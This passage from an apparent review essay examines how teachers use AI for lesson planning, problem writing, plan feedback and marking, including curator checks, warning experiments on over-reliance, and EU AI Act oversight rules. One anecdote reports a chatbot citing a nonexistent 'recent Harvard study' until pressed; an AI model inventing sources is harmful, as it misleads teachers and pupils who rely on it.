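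The plan also wrongly places the angles of incidence and reflection in the same plane as the reflecting surface. They lie in a plane at right angles to it. It gives shaving mirrors as an example of a magnified real image, but a shaving mirror forms a virtual one, which is why the face appears the right way up. In an example written for Karnataka, the plan describes the image of a temple in the pool in front of it as upright, when it is upside down.

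We can't tell from one plan how common such mistakes are. But researchers don't usually choose one of their worst plans as the sample, and a curator with a science degree could have caught all four mistakes. If this plan is typical, 92 content corrections in 965 English plans were far too few, and the curators were over-relying on the AI. The researchers could test this by having a second curator check some of the plans, or by planting errors as Goulas and colleagues did.

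A missed error spreads because teachers share the plans. Teachers made 1,480 copies of Kannada plans, or about 57 of each if the 26 plans that the researchers analysed were the only ones available. At that rate, a correction or a missed error could have reached dozens of classes. The project also aimed to spare teachers the work of finding errors, so they had good reason to think that someone had already checked the plans.

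### What teachers did with the plans

Teachers edited only 85 of the 5,542 plans they made on the platform, or 1.5%. Dennison and colleagues argue that this doesn't show blind trust. In interviews with 22 of the teachers, many said they adapted the plans in their heads, adding activities from training sessions, colleagues and WhatsApp groups.

This is plausible because the plans teachers submit were never a full account of the lesson. The English teacher said that one lesson takes 10 to 15 class periods to teach, but its plan is a page long. About 61% of users made all their plans in a single day, which suggests that many wanted them mainly to keep on file.

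However, the evidence for this mental editing comes from teachers' own accounts, and the researchers didn't observe lessons. They add that newer teachers tended to follow written plans more closely. The 22 interviewees had 7 to 27 years' experience, so the interviews provide little evidence about the teachers most likely to use a plan unchanged.

Some officials still demand handwritten plans because they think copying a plan out makes a teacher engage with it, but teachers can copy out an AI plan just as easily. Every Shiksha Copilot document also carries the teacher's name, which teachers liked because it helped them show officials that the plan was theirs. This is an odd feature for a tool meant to keep teachers involved in the work, since the name doesn't show whether the teacher has studied the plan or even read it.

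In surveys before and three months after they got the tool, 406 teachers reported spending an average of 2.02 fewer hours a week on lesson planning. Their stress about teaching demands also fell, by 0.72 points on a seven-point scale. The study had no control group, and the platform's records make two hours look too high. The roughly 1,020 users made about 5.4 plans each. Even if every plan saved the full 90 minutes, each user would have saved about eight hours, or less than an hour a week over a ten-week term. Teachers may also have saved time looking for activities. But the second survey came near the end of the school year, when there is probably less to plan, and teachers who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer it.

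Teachers also said their teaching had changed. They reported using about six of the plans' classroom activities each, and a social science teacher described earlier lessons as "just one way", with the teacher talking. The four mentors who trained and supported the teachers thought activities were becoming more common. Nobody tested the pupils, so it is unknown whether they learned more.

Teachers complained about both the plans and conditions in their schools. The plans had no pictures, which made a maths lesson on parallelograms hard to follow. Material labelled "beginner" assumed skills that some pupils didn't have, and the plans often repeated the same treasure hunts and matching exercises. One maths teacher would trust AI on local geography but not to deliver a lesson, because it "doesn't know the background of my students". Another teacher described a staffing shortage that no lesson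 plan can fix, with three teachers handling seven classes.

Some AI output also reached teachers without a curator's check. In the final month, teachers used a new feature to generate 211 question papers. Curators did not review these, although they had repeatedly found wrong answers in test questions. The 146 most active teachers could generate whole new plans with no curator involved.

Over the same period, the share of surveyed teachers who had never used ChatGPT fell from over 43% to about 11%. Some would have tried it anyway, but the project probably introduced many teachers to ChatGPT, which has no curators. One experienced teacher joked that she might "stop thinking about the topics" because she could get information from the AI so easily.

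### Maths teachers who rewrote problems with ChatGPT

Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, studied teachers who applied their judgment while the AI was still drafting. Seven American middle-school maths teachers used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to rewrite textbook problems around their pupils' interests, such as sports, food or social media. After two hours of training, they worked over Zoom while two researchers watched and asked them to explain what they were doing. In two rounds they produced 143 problems, which their 521 seventh-grade pupils did as classwork or homework.

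The teachers sent ChatGPT 558 prompts, or about four per problem. They used the first prompt for each problem to request a new version and the rest to revise it. In 105 of the 415 follow-up prompts, the teacher named a brand, celebrity or game to include, and in 64 the teacher asked for a more believable situation. In one problem, the curtain rods that seventh-graders were buying became posters. Another problem was about a plane. ChatGPT changed the plane to a car, and the teacher then had to ask it to "make the driver obey the speed limit".

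Teachers made other changes to keep the maths sound. One pointed out that "you cannot have half a coin", and another told ChatGPT to use decimals, as in the original problem. In some prompts, teachers asked for fewer words. Teachers in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* also often shortened AI feedback. A few prompts dealt with bias or unsuitable content, such as a problem that tracked a person's weight and one in which ChatGPT had changed a boy and a girl into two boys.

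These teachers clearly used professional judgment, and far more visibly than the Munich trainees did. But they were volunteers whom the researchers paid and trained, and they had to justify their choices aloud. The study shows what teachers can catch under those conditions, but not how much they would catch in everyday lesson planning.

Each new version of a problem took about four minutes, so one new version of a ten-problem assignment would take about 40. Walkington and colleagues had hoped for four versions of each problem to suit different interests, but they soon saw that this was unrealistic, since it would have taken nearly three hours per assignment. Some of the four minutes was spent talking, though. Teachers and researchers exchanged an average of 210 words per problem, perhaps a minute and a half of speech.

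On a scale from 1 to 5, pupils rated the problems only 2.46 for interest and 2.53 for how well they matched their own interests. In written comments, 163 answers implied that a problem was interesting and 243 implied that it wasn't. Many pupils wanted problems more specific to them, and one suggested cats or "cute harp seals". A chatbot that deals directly with pupils could write a problem about harp seals for one child, which a teacher can't do.

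These results don't show whether the teachers' review helped. No pupils got ChatGPT's unreviewed versions or rated the original textbook problems, so the rating of 2.5 may be better or worse than either would have received. The study also didn't measure learning. Ratings seemed to be highest for problems that took three to five prompts, but the differences were small, and problems that need many prompts may be harder ones that pupils like less.

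Pupils rarely commented on realism, though the teachers had put a good deal of effort into it. Only 13 answers mentioned an unrealistic situation in a problem, and 5 mentioned unrealistic numbers. Pupils may not care about realism, or the teachers may have already removed the problems' unrealistic details, such as the half coins and the speeding driver. To find out, the researchers could use their chat logs to give some pupils ChatGPT's first drafts and others the finished problems, then compare the pupils' ratings and answers.

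### A coach that comments on the trainee's plan

The Lesson Planning Coach is a customised version of ChatGPT for trainees at Curtin University in Western Australia. Vernholz and colleagues explain that the university's planning and placement courses together have about 1,300 enrolments, too many for staff to comment promptly on every plan. Trainees who haven't written a plan get a list of questions to think about. The others upload their plan, get comments, revise it and upload it again.

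The coach rates the plan's goals, content, methods, media, assessment, timing and attention to what pupils already know, giving each a red, yellow or green light. The goal "Students will understand photosynthesis" would get a red light because a teacher can't observe understanding. The coach would suggest instead that pupils explain the role of chlorophyll using a labelled diagram.

That is good advice, but it also shows how feedback can turn back into drafting. A trainee can paste in the coach's finished goal and move on to the next red light. After a few rounds, she might have a green plan in which the AI made most of the decisions, even though its instructions forbid it to generate a full plan. She would learn more if the coach first flagged the goal as too vague and offered a rewrite only after she had tried one herself.

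The comments can also be wrong. A trainee who trusts the coach too much might spoil a good plan by following a bad suggestion, or stop looking for faults once the coach marks everything green. The coach's only information about her pupils is what she has written about them.

The coach was built to reduce over-reliance, but whether it does is still untested. Vernholz and colleagues developed it by comparing sample feedback from three chatbots, revising the chatbots' instructions over four weeks, and having six course coordinators review the result. The reviewers' feedback led to changes in wording and curriculum links, which is useful quality control but doesn't show any effect on trainees.

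The first study of the coach will survey about 60 trainees before and after they use it. The survey will measure their confidence in planning, because the coach's feedback is meant to build confidence through praise, examples and small revisions. But trainees can become more confident without becoming more skilled, and some of the Indonesian trainees blamed their weak plans on overconfidence in ChatGPT. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't separate the coach's effect from that of the course the trainees are taking at the same time. A better test would be to have experts score a plan that each trainee writes without help at the end.

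There is little evidence from similar tools. In *Besties with bots*, Yang and Appleget (2025) studied AI as an evaluator of trainees' plans through an activity in a focus-group interview. This method can show what trainees think of the comments, but not whether they plan better afterwards. *Teaching Teachers in the Age of AI*, an essay by a teacher educator, describes making AI critique one of several checkpoints while trainees gradually take over the planning. Several checkpoints seem sensible, since a tutor or classmate might catch problems the AI misses, but the essay draws on teaching experience and doesn't measure results.

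### When to use judgment, and who does the work

| | Shiksha Copilot | ChatGPT with maths teachers | Lesson Planning Coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the draft | AI | AI | The trainee |
| When people use judgment | Curators before and after the draft; teachers before the lesson | The teacher, prompt by prompt during drafting | The trainee while writing, then when weighing the AI's comments |
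| Labour | 23 curators, 4 mentors, three hours' training per teacher | About four minutes per problem, two hours' training | The trainee writes and revises a whole plan |
| What researchers measured | Edits; teachers' reports of time, stress and teaching | Prompts, time, pupils' interest | No effects on trainees yet |
| What is still unknown | Pupils' learning; errors that curators missed | Pupils' learning; whether the review helped | Whether trainees plan better |

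Judgment seems to help most before the AI has written a full draft. Shiksha Copilot's curators rewrote the objectives heavily but changed little in the polished plans that followed, even when a plan wrongly showed a temple's reflection in water as upright. Better objectives may have produced better plans that needed less correction, but people are also more likely to add to a short, thin list than to a plan that looks finished. A school could easily copy this early step by having teachers write the objectives themselves before they ask AI for anything.

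Checking a draft takes the least work per teacher when many teachers share the result. A Shiksha Copilot curator corrects a plan once for everyone who copies it, though each teacher still has to adapt it. Walkington's teachers made problems mainly for their own pupils, so each had to do all the checking. Sharing the finished problems would spread that work, but they would fit a particular class less closely.

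The coach doesn't save a trainee any planning time and probably adds some, since she writes the whole plan and then revises it, but she learns to plan by doing that work. An experienced teacher with a form to file gains more from a generated draft, provided somebody competent checks it.

*Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (2026), a report on the teachers' platform Colleague AI, lists one feature that writes lesson plans and another that scores them against a set of criteria, so that teachers can compare their own judgment with the AI's. As with marking, teachers should score a plan themselves before they see the AI's score. If the AI both writes and scores the plan, they may never judge it themselves, and a good score may persuade them that they don't need to.

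None of these trials compares AI that drafts with AI that gives feedback. Researchers could randomly assign trainees to a drafting tool, an AI coach that gives feedback, or neither for a term, then have all of them plan a lesson without AI a few months later. They would need to supervise at least some of the planning during the term to be sure trainees with the coach wrote their own plans.

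## Training teachers to question AI output

Trainees can accept an AI coach's comments as uncritically as an AI lesson plan, so they need to be able to judge the output of any AI tool they use. Teacher educators have begun to teach this skill directly. Most have evaluated their teaching by asking trainees what they think of AI, which is much easier than measuring whether they catch more mistakes.

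### Judging ChatGPT against four criteria

In spring 2023, Farahnaz Sadidi and Thomas Prestel tried to teach 39 trainee physics teachers at TU Dresden to question AI output, as they describe in *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content*. The trainees first rated the quality and helpfulness of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 5, though 15 of them had never used it and were guessing. They then read tenth-grade lesson plans on sound written by ChatGPT 3.5 and discussed them in groups.

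For homework, the trainees had ChatGPT plan lessons on energy and power for seventh-graders and judged its answers against four criteria. An answer was clear if its terms fitted the context and it stated its assumptions, correct if the physics was right, appropriate if it suited the pupils' grade and prior knowledge, and precise if nothing in it needed further explanation. In a second session, the trainees discussed their judgements and rated ChatGPT again.

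The trainees found plenty to criticise in ChatGPT's output. It had defined energy as the ability to perform work, and trainees objected that this explains one technical term with another, which is a fair complaint about a lesson for twelve-year-olds. ChatGPT also listed the idea that energy exists only as electricity as a pupil misconception, and another trainee objected that any pupil would quickly see through it. This complaint may be wrong, because beginning teachers often overestimate what pupils know. Sadidi and Prestel don't report checking whether the trainees' criticisms were right.

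The average quality rating fell from 3.16 to 2.66, or about 0.6 standard deviations. The average helpfulness rating fell from 3.31 to 3.08, which could easily be due to chance. Three trainees lowered their helpfulness rating by two points and three raised it by two, including one who liked getting a quick, clear answer that is often hard to find in books.

Some trainees who listed serious faults in ChatGPT's answers still rated them highly. Sadidi and Prestel attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. They may be right, but a trainee could also reasonably think a superficial draft is worth having.

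A lower opinion of ChatGPT doesn't show that a trainee will check its next plan. She might check more carefully, stop using it, or carry on as before, and her questionnaire would look the same in all three cases. The Munich trainees also thought poorly of ChatGPT's output but handed in most of it unchanged. The Dresden exercise had no comparison group, so the ratings might have fallen just because the trainees had used ChatGPT for homework.

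Before the trainees had the criteria, all 39 noticed that "understand" is a poor learning goal, a standard point in German teacher training. But 38 of them missed that ChatGPT's tasks on sound had no real-world context, although their introductory course had also covered the need for one. One task only asked pupils to explain amplitude, frequency and wavelength. A lesson with a context might start with the collapse of the Tacoma Bridge, a traditional introduction to resonance.

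The Munich trainees' ChatGPT tasks had the same weakness. None of the four criteria requires a real-world context, so a task could meet all of them and still have this weakness. A fifth criterion would fix that, but no list can cover everything that might be wrong with a lesson.

### Opinions, knowledge and better prompts

Other courses have changed trainees' opinions of AI in both directions. In *Pre-service Teacher Perceptions of ChatGPT for Lesson Plan Generation*, trainees thought less of ChatGPT after analysing its plans, though they still meant to use it and revise the output. In *Integrating Generative AI Lesson Planning in Pre-Service Teacher Training*, a conference paper from April 2026, trainees thought better of AI after a five-week course. Both changes could be improvements if the first group was too trusting at the start and the second too suspicious. To find out, the researchers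 would have to compare the trainees' opinions with the quality of what they were judging.

Some evaluations have measured teachers' knowledge of AI instead. *Fostering AI literacy in education* reports on a course for secondary-school teachers with a comparison group, in which the trained teachers improved in general knowledge of AI and in telling AI tools from other software. AI4T, a randomised trial of a teachers' course in five countries, collected questionnaires from 738 teachers and 7,551 students, and its *Comparative European Evaluation Report* (2024) lists the outcomes for teachers as their knowledge, perceptions and use of AI. Teachers who know how a chatbot works may still miss flaws in its output, such as a physics question that leaves out the time.

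Teachers' ratings of their own knowledge are even weaker evidence. On an American technology course in spring 2025, 37 trainees planned lessons with a customised ChatGPT. Their self-ratings rose significantly on all five scales, but their lesson plan scores changed only modestly. They may have learned things that take longer to show up in a plan, or just become more comfortable with the vocabulary.

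In *From Macro to Culturally Responsive and Sustaining Contextualized Micro-Prompts*, Ewart describes a 12-week course at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada in which 52 trainees learned to put more of their own knowledge into their prompts. They worked through four kinds of prompt, starting with broad requests, then making them more specific, adding details about pupils' cultures and finally fitting them to a particular class. A trainee might begin by asking for a lesson on fractions and end by asking for one suited to a class that is planning a shared meal and includes several pupils who have just arrived from Syria.

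The trainees' average prompting score rose from 2.84 to 4.35, and the average score for their AI-supported plans rose from 3.05 to 4.28 on a rubric for how well a plan combines technology, teaching and subject content. The study had no comparison group. The plan scores also compare plans made with broad prompts to plans made with detailed ones, so the gain may mostly show that ChatGPT writes a better plan when it knows more about the class.

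Writing detailed prompts is worth teaching, but it is a different skill from noticing that ChatGPT has got a culture wrong. Ewart reports that trainees moved from accepting AI output uncritically to evaluating it carefully, though this finding comes from an analysis of themes in qualitative data, not from a test. Detailed prompts could make errors harder to catch, because a plan that mentions the pupils' own food and festivals looks as if its writer knew them.

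Ewart's *Leveraging Generative AI for Culturally Responsive Teaching* reports early findings from a larger project using the same method, with 292 educators, including trainees, teachers and university staff. After the training, 92% planned to keep using AI for lesson planning, but only 22% reported being more aware of culturally responsive teaching. They also became less concerned about bias in AI, which Ewart links to a better understanding of how to use it responsibly. But the stereotyped material in Hawai'i suggests that their concerns were partly justified. Less concern is an improvement only if the educators have become better at finding bias, and the early findings don't include a test of that.

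### Tests with planted errors

A stricter test, given before and after a course, would show teachers a mix of good AI output and output with planted errors, and count both the errors they caught and the good output they rejected. No published course for teachers seems to have included such a test.

*EduPanel* (2026) shows how hard it might be to train teachers to question AI output, though it did not involve a course. Experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They caught 44% of the wrong ratings and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the ratings that were four points out, but only 29% of those that were two points out.

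The experts' own ratings limited the damage when they missed an AI error. They revised 21% of these ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. Keeping one's own rating protects well against bad suggestions, but it also leaves little benefit from good ones.

The researchers who ran the Greek grading experiment have planned a trial of a course that would include a similar test. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (2026), they intended to recruit 1,200 teachers for an eight-week course, with half starting later as a control group. The first five weeks cover using AI for tasks such as lesson planning. For the last three, half of the teachers who started first learn to check AI output for errors and bias, and the other half learn about digital tools without AI, such as online quizzes. Teachers grade work with AI suggestions of varying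 strictness at the start, after week five and at the end.

This design can separate learning to question AI from learning to use it. This matters because, in the Greek experiment, teachers who were confident with technology deferred more to a harsh mark from AI. Five weeks of practice with AI might make teachers more confident and therefore less careful, and the survey after week five could show whether it does.

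With 300 teachers in each of the last two groups, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations. If many teachers drop out, it could reliably detect only a larger one. The final test comes straight after the module on checking, when teachers will know what the researchers hope to see. A test a few months later would better measure their habits. The course was due to end in June 2026, and the entry, last updated in February, gives no results.

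### Warnings in a medical task

Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told The Educator in *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* that "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong." She wants to show teachers how and when their judgment is likely to be wrong. Still, warnings are easy to give, so it is worth knowing how much they help. The guide for science teachers in England included a warning, but everyone who was given ChatGPT also got the guide, so the trial can't show the warning's own effect.

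Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors sorting pictures of tissue samples. Each picture mixed dark and light cells, and the more common colour showed whether the patient had an invented disease. Participants first had to get five out of six samples right in practice. They then sorted 60 samples with an AI suggestion above each. The suggestion was wrong for ten samples, all with the same nearly even mixture of colours. Finally, they sorted 25 more with the AI switched off.

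The table shows how often people made mistakes on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What participants read about AI | Errors with AI on | Errors with AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 175 students | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
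| 2: 198 adults | It can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| | Only that it can reduce human error | 30% | 28% |
| 3: 243 adults | It can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| | Only that it can reduce human error | 35% | 24% |
| | The warning, but they never had AI advice | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, people who had read about AI's errors followed its bad advice about half as often as people who hadn't. Vicente and Matute also conclude that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy rate. The difference between those two groups was in that direction, but it wasn't significant in the comparisons they report.

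In the third experiment, the general warning from the second made almost no difference while the AI was on, and people with AI made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people without it. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped once the AI was off, because the unwarned group then did significantly worse than people who had never had AI, and the warned group did not. However, the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

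Chance could explain the apparent contradiction between the second and third experiments. Together, they suggest that while the AI is on, the warning prevents about nine errors per hundred samples that the AI gets wrong. That is a decent effect for two sentences of text, though most of the harm remains. The warning also seems to have had no downside, since people made few errors on the samples the AI got right, whether or not they had read it.

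### A four-minute lesson in Estonia

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, found a less encouraging result with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. One group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, with screenshots of its mistakes and tips for using it. The other group read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. Both groups then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

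Pupils who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%, a significant difference. On these figures, the text nearly doubled under-reliance without clearly reducing over-reliance.

The paper's title is too definite, because 36 pupils are too few to show that the lesson didn't work. Over-reliance fell by seven percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of 13. The fall is close to the roughly nine points in the medical experiments, so the two sets of results may not conflict about over-reliance. They differ more clearly in harm, since the Estonian text made pupils reject good advice and the medical warning didn't.

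Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made pupils suspicious of ChatGPT in general, because such suspicion should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance did fall slightly, and the study was too small to tell whether the fall was real, so general suspicion still seems to me the simplest explanation.

### Why a warning might work in one task and backfire in another

The biggest difference is probably how easily people could check the advice. Anyone who looked carefully at a tissue sample could see which colour was more common. The puzzles were much harder. In one, Tiit thinks his clock is 5 minutes fast, but it is 10 minutes slow. Leo thinks his clock is 10 minutes slow, but it is 5 minutes fast. When Tiit thinks it is 12:00, what time does Leo think it is?

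In the clock puzzle, ChatGPT went wrong at the first step by making Tiit's clock show 11:55. It must show 12:05, so the real time is 12:15, Leo's clock shows 12:20, and Leo thinks it is 12:30. Half of the 36 pupils accepted ChatGPT's answer, and 17 of the 18 who rejected it picked another wrong answer. Across the four puzzles that ChatGPT got wrong, pupils rejected its answer 69 times but found the right one only 22 times.

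A warning can make people doubt AI answers, but it doesn't help them identify which ones are wrong or correct them. People who can't check the answers can only become more suspicious of all of them, so they reject good ones too. A warning should therefore help a teacher checking a mark against a list of right and wrong answers more than a trainee checking a physics task she couldn't have written well herself.

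The experiments differed in other ways. The medical AI always failed on the same kind of sample, so an alert participant could learn when to ignore it, while each puzzle contained a different mistake. Participants in the medical experiment had also practised the sorting before the AI started giving advice. The Estonian pupils may have already known ChatGPT's weaknesses, since those who read the longer text didn't report learning significantly more about its limitations. Giving the same warning to people doing easy and hard versions of one task would show how much checking matters.

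Other evidence suggests that telling people to be sceptical is a poor substitute for teaching them where to look for errors. In two image-sorting experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, summarised by the German research programme TRR 318, telling people to question every piece of AI advice didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse. They did notice when the advice deteriorated and trusted it less, but their trust didn't fully recover when it improved again.

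More specific lessons seem to have mixed effects too. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), researchers taught people about patterns in a language model's mistakes and had them predict when it would fail on exam questions. Their predictions improved in 10 subjects and got worse in 4. Such lessons also go out of date when the model changes, so a course built on ChatGPT 3.5's errors would now teach people to look for the wrong ones.

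### Practice instead of reading

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13- to 15-year-olds in France did better with a chatbot after a two-hour workshop. The pupils discussed common faults in AI answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out something important.

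The 76 pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the vague prompts, compared with 67% for 40 pupils who hadn't attended. When they accepted one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also scored slightly higher on the problems, with 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. Unlike the Estonian text, the workshop doesn't seem to have made pupils suspicious of everything, since they accepted nearly as many of the good prompts as the others did (74% and 79%).

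The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the workshop classes may have been better at science to begin with. Two days is also a short time. The study still weakly supports practice over reading, because the pupils practised on other subjects and then applied the habit to science.

Questionnaires may be a poor way to evaluate courses for teachers. In this study, Clerc and colleagues asked pupils how much they trusted AI, how useful they found it and how well they monitored their own thinking. The answers predicted neither the pupils' behaviour nor their marks, and the correlation between their answers about AI and their marks was only 0.01. The questionnaire about AI hadn't been validated for this age group, and adults may know themselves better than pupils do. Still, most evaluations of courses for teachers rely on questionnaires of this kind.

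A similar workshop for trainees could use faults researchers have already found. Trainees might solve ten AI-written physics tasks as a pupil would, then learn which ones lacked a number needed for the solution. This would give them practice at checking, which a warning or a general lecture on AI does not. The workshop should work best in the trainees' own subject, because looking for missing numbers in physics tasks does not teach someone to spot a misleading account of Captain Cook.

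### What the large programmes teach

UNESCO published an AI competency framework for teachers in 2024 as a guide for people who design courses and policies. It sets out 15 competencies, one at each of three levels in five areas, including ethics, the basics of AI and teaching with AI. Adopting the framework does not give a ministry evidence that teachers trained on it catch more errors. Getting that evidence would require building a course on the framework and comparing that course with another.

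Hossain, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy*, reviewed 67 studies and found that the studies concentrated on knowledge and skills. They argue that most existing frameworks predate chatbots and don't prepare a teacher to judge whether an AI-written test question is plausible but false. Their own framework, aligned with UNESCO's, has six parts, including critical evaluation, and describes teachers at beginning, competent and advanced levels. They present it as a set of ideas for others to test.

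In *Teacher–AI Collaboration and the Professionalization of Teachers in the Age of Automation*, Costache, Verhoeff and Gorissen (2026) also conclude from a systematic review that teachers need more than technical training. That seems right, but it leaves open what the extra training should be. More trials like the Greek researchers' would help to answer that.

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a large teachers' union, runs the National Academy for AI Instruction in New York with its local affiliate. The academy's backers are Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all sell AI. AFT's *AI is coming for critical thinking. Teachers are fighting back* describes a session in which about 50 teachers tried to decide which of two dog photographs AI had made. They were split, and some suspected the real dog because its legs looked crooked and the cushion under it had no creases.

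That lesson was useful because it showed how badly people judge whether something is real by its appearance. One of the instructors, a director at Microsoft, concluded that people should first ask where it came from. Another described a chatbot that cited "a recent Harvard study" and, when he pressed it, responded that the study didn't exist. Teachers can apply this right away by looking up every source in an AI-written worksheet before handing it out. Checking sources won't reveal that an otherwise accurate lesson leaves out the Disabilities Act.

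Most of the session was about pupils who use AI to avoid thinking. Teachers learned to look for this risk in their lesson plans and to respond with short handwritten tasks, discussions and exercises where pupils find the mistake in a wrong answer. These methods are sensible but address pupils' reliance on AI more than the teachers' own.

Companies that sell AI have more reason to encourage teachers to use it carefully than to use it less. Their involvement doesn't make the teaching wrong, and this session was hardly an advertisement, but a course can be excellent on checking output without covering whether a task needed AI. The union's article describes the session but reports no evaluation of the academy. The academy could start one at little cost by asking teachers to find a few faults planted in a lesson plan when they arrive, and in another a few months after they leave.

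## Rules that make the teacher answerable for AI output

Training can show teachers how to check AI output, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for errors they miss. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will give vendors and schools legal duties when AI helps to mark pupils' work, but it hardly covers lesson planning. England and Australia have issued guidance for schools instead. In Pakistan's Punjab province, the education department had issued no guidelines on teachers' use of AI when researchers interviewed teachers there in 2026, so many of those teachers were setting their own rules.

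### When the EU treats a marking tool as high-risk

The Act's rules on human oversight apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists eight areas, including education. In education, it covers AI intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including when a school uses the results to steer a pupil's learning. It also covers AI for admissions, for judging what level of education someone can enter, and for detecting cheating in tests.

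The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples of which tools are high-risk. A tool that proposes grades for quizzes or exams is high-risk if they count towards a final evaluation. A learning assistant that reports on each pupil after every unit is also high-risk if the teacher uses the reports to decide end-of-year grades. A pronunciation tool is not listed as high-risk if only pupils use its feedback.

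A listed tool can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it has no real influence on a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* lists four cases: the tool does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or helps someone prepare for an assessment. A program that only averages the year's grades is exempt, as is one that checks a teacher's finished exam for ambiguous wording. A tool is never exempt if it profiles people, which means processing their personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their behaviour or interests.

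These exemptions favour teachers who mark first and consult the software afterwards, an order that also protects against anchoring. Software that suggests a mark for a teacher to confirm is high-risk, but software that flags odd patterns in marks the teacher has already given is exempt, provided a person reviews the flags.

The education section of Annex III doesn't mention lesson plans, worksheets or slides. The Commission also exempts a tool that suggests questions to check whether a student is ready for a course, because it only helps the teacher prepare. The oversight rules therefore probably wouldn't apply to software that writes a physics question with a number missing, or a civics lesson that leaves out the Disabilities Act. They don't seem to cover tools for writing behaviour plans either. Feedback on practice essays is harder to classify. Annex III includes evaluations that steer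 learning, which seems to describe feedback, but in the Commission's examples the classification depends mostly on whether the output affects a grade.

The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may change. The draft came out on 19 May, more than three months after the legal deadline, and the Commission took comments until late July.

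### What an overseer must be able to do

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. Providers must also enable the overseer to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about what a provider must do.

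A platform might mark 30 essays and show the teacher a column of marks with one button to accept them all. The vendor would probably have to tell her if the software hardly ever gives top marks, and would have to let her change any mark or discard the whole batch. Article 14 doesn't forbid the button, so a critic would have to argue that the button makes effective oversight impossible.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the way the Act divides responsibility doesn't match the causes of the bias. In a school, for example, the vendor controls what the teacher sees on the screen, but the head decides how much time she has for marking.

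Awareness also protects little, as the medical experiments with warnings showed. Letting teachers override the AI is not enough either, since the Greek teachers were free to change the wrong marks but left much of the error in place.

It is unclear how an inspector would tell good oversight from bad. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises automation bias. One practical test would be to slip a few wrong AI marks into a real batch, count how many the teachers correct, and fix the rest before pupils see them. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the Act requires two competent people, with some exceptions, to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but Article 14 has no such rule for grades.

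### What falls to the vendor, the school and the teacher

The Act places the duties for using an AI system on the "deployer". The definition, as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, covers any person or body using an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. A school that buys a marking tool is normally its deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what the school must do.

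| Who | Main duties for a high-risk marking tool |
|---|---|
| Provider (the vendor) | Build in the means of oversight, or identify measures for the school to take; document and register any claim that the tool is exempt |
| Deployer (normally the school) | Follow the instructions; assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the tool and report risks; keep its logs for at least six months; tell pupils that it is using AI to help decide their grades |
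| Teacher overseeing the tool | None of her own in these articles, unless she is also the deployer |

The Act therefore gives the teacher powers but puts the duties on the vendor and the school. Whether she has to answer for missing a wrong mark depends mainly on her employer and her country's rules for teachers.

Article 26 does not list time among the things a school must provide. "Support" could include it, but the article also leaves schools, as deployers, free to organise their own resources. A school could argue that a trained teacher with permission to change marks is enough, even if she has 150 marks to check before Monday.

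A teacher who pastes essays into ChatGPT from her own account is a harder case. Marking is professional work, so the exception for personal use doesn't cover her. It would be odd to treat the school as the deployer of a system it doesn't know about, so she may be the deployer herself. Taylor Wessing adds that a deployer who puts an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use can sometimes count as a provider too. A school that told its staff to grade with a general chatbot might therefore take on the vendor's duties as well as its own.

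### A delay until December 2027

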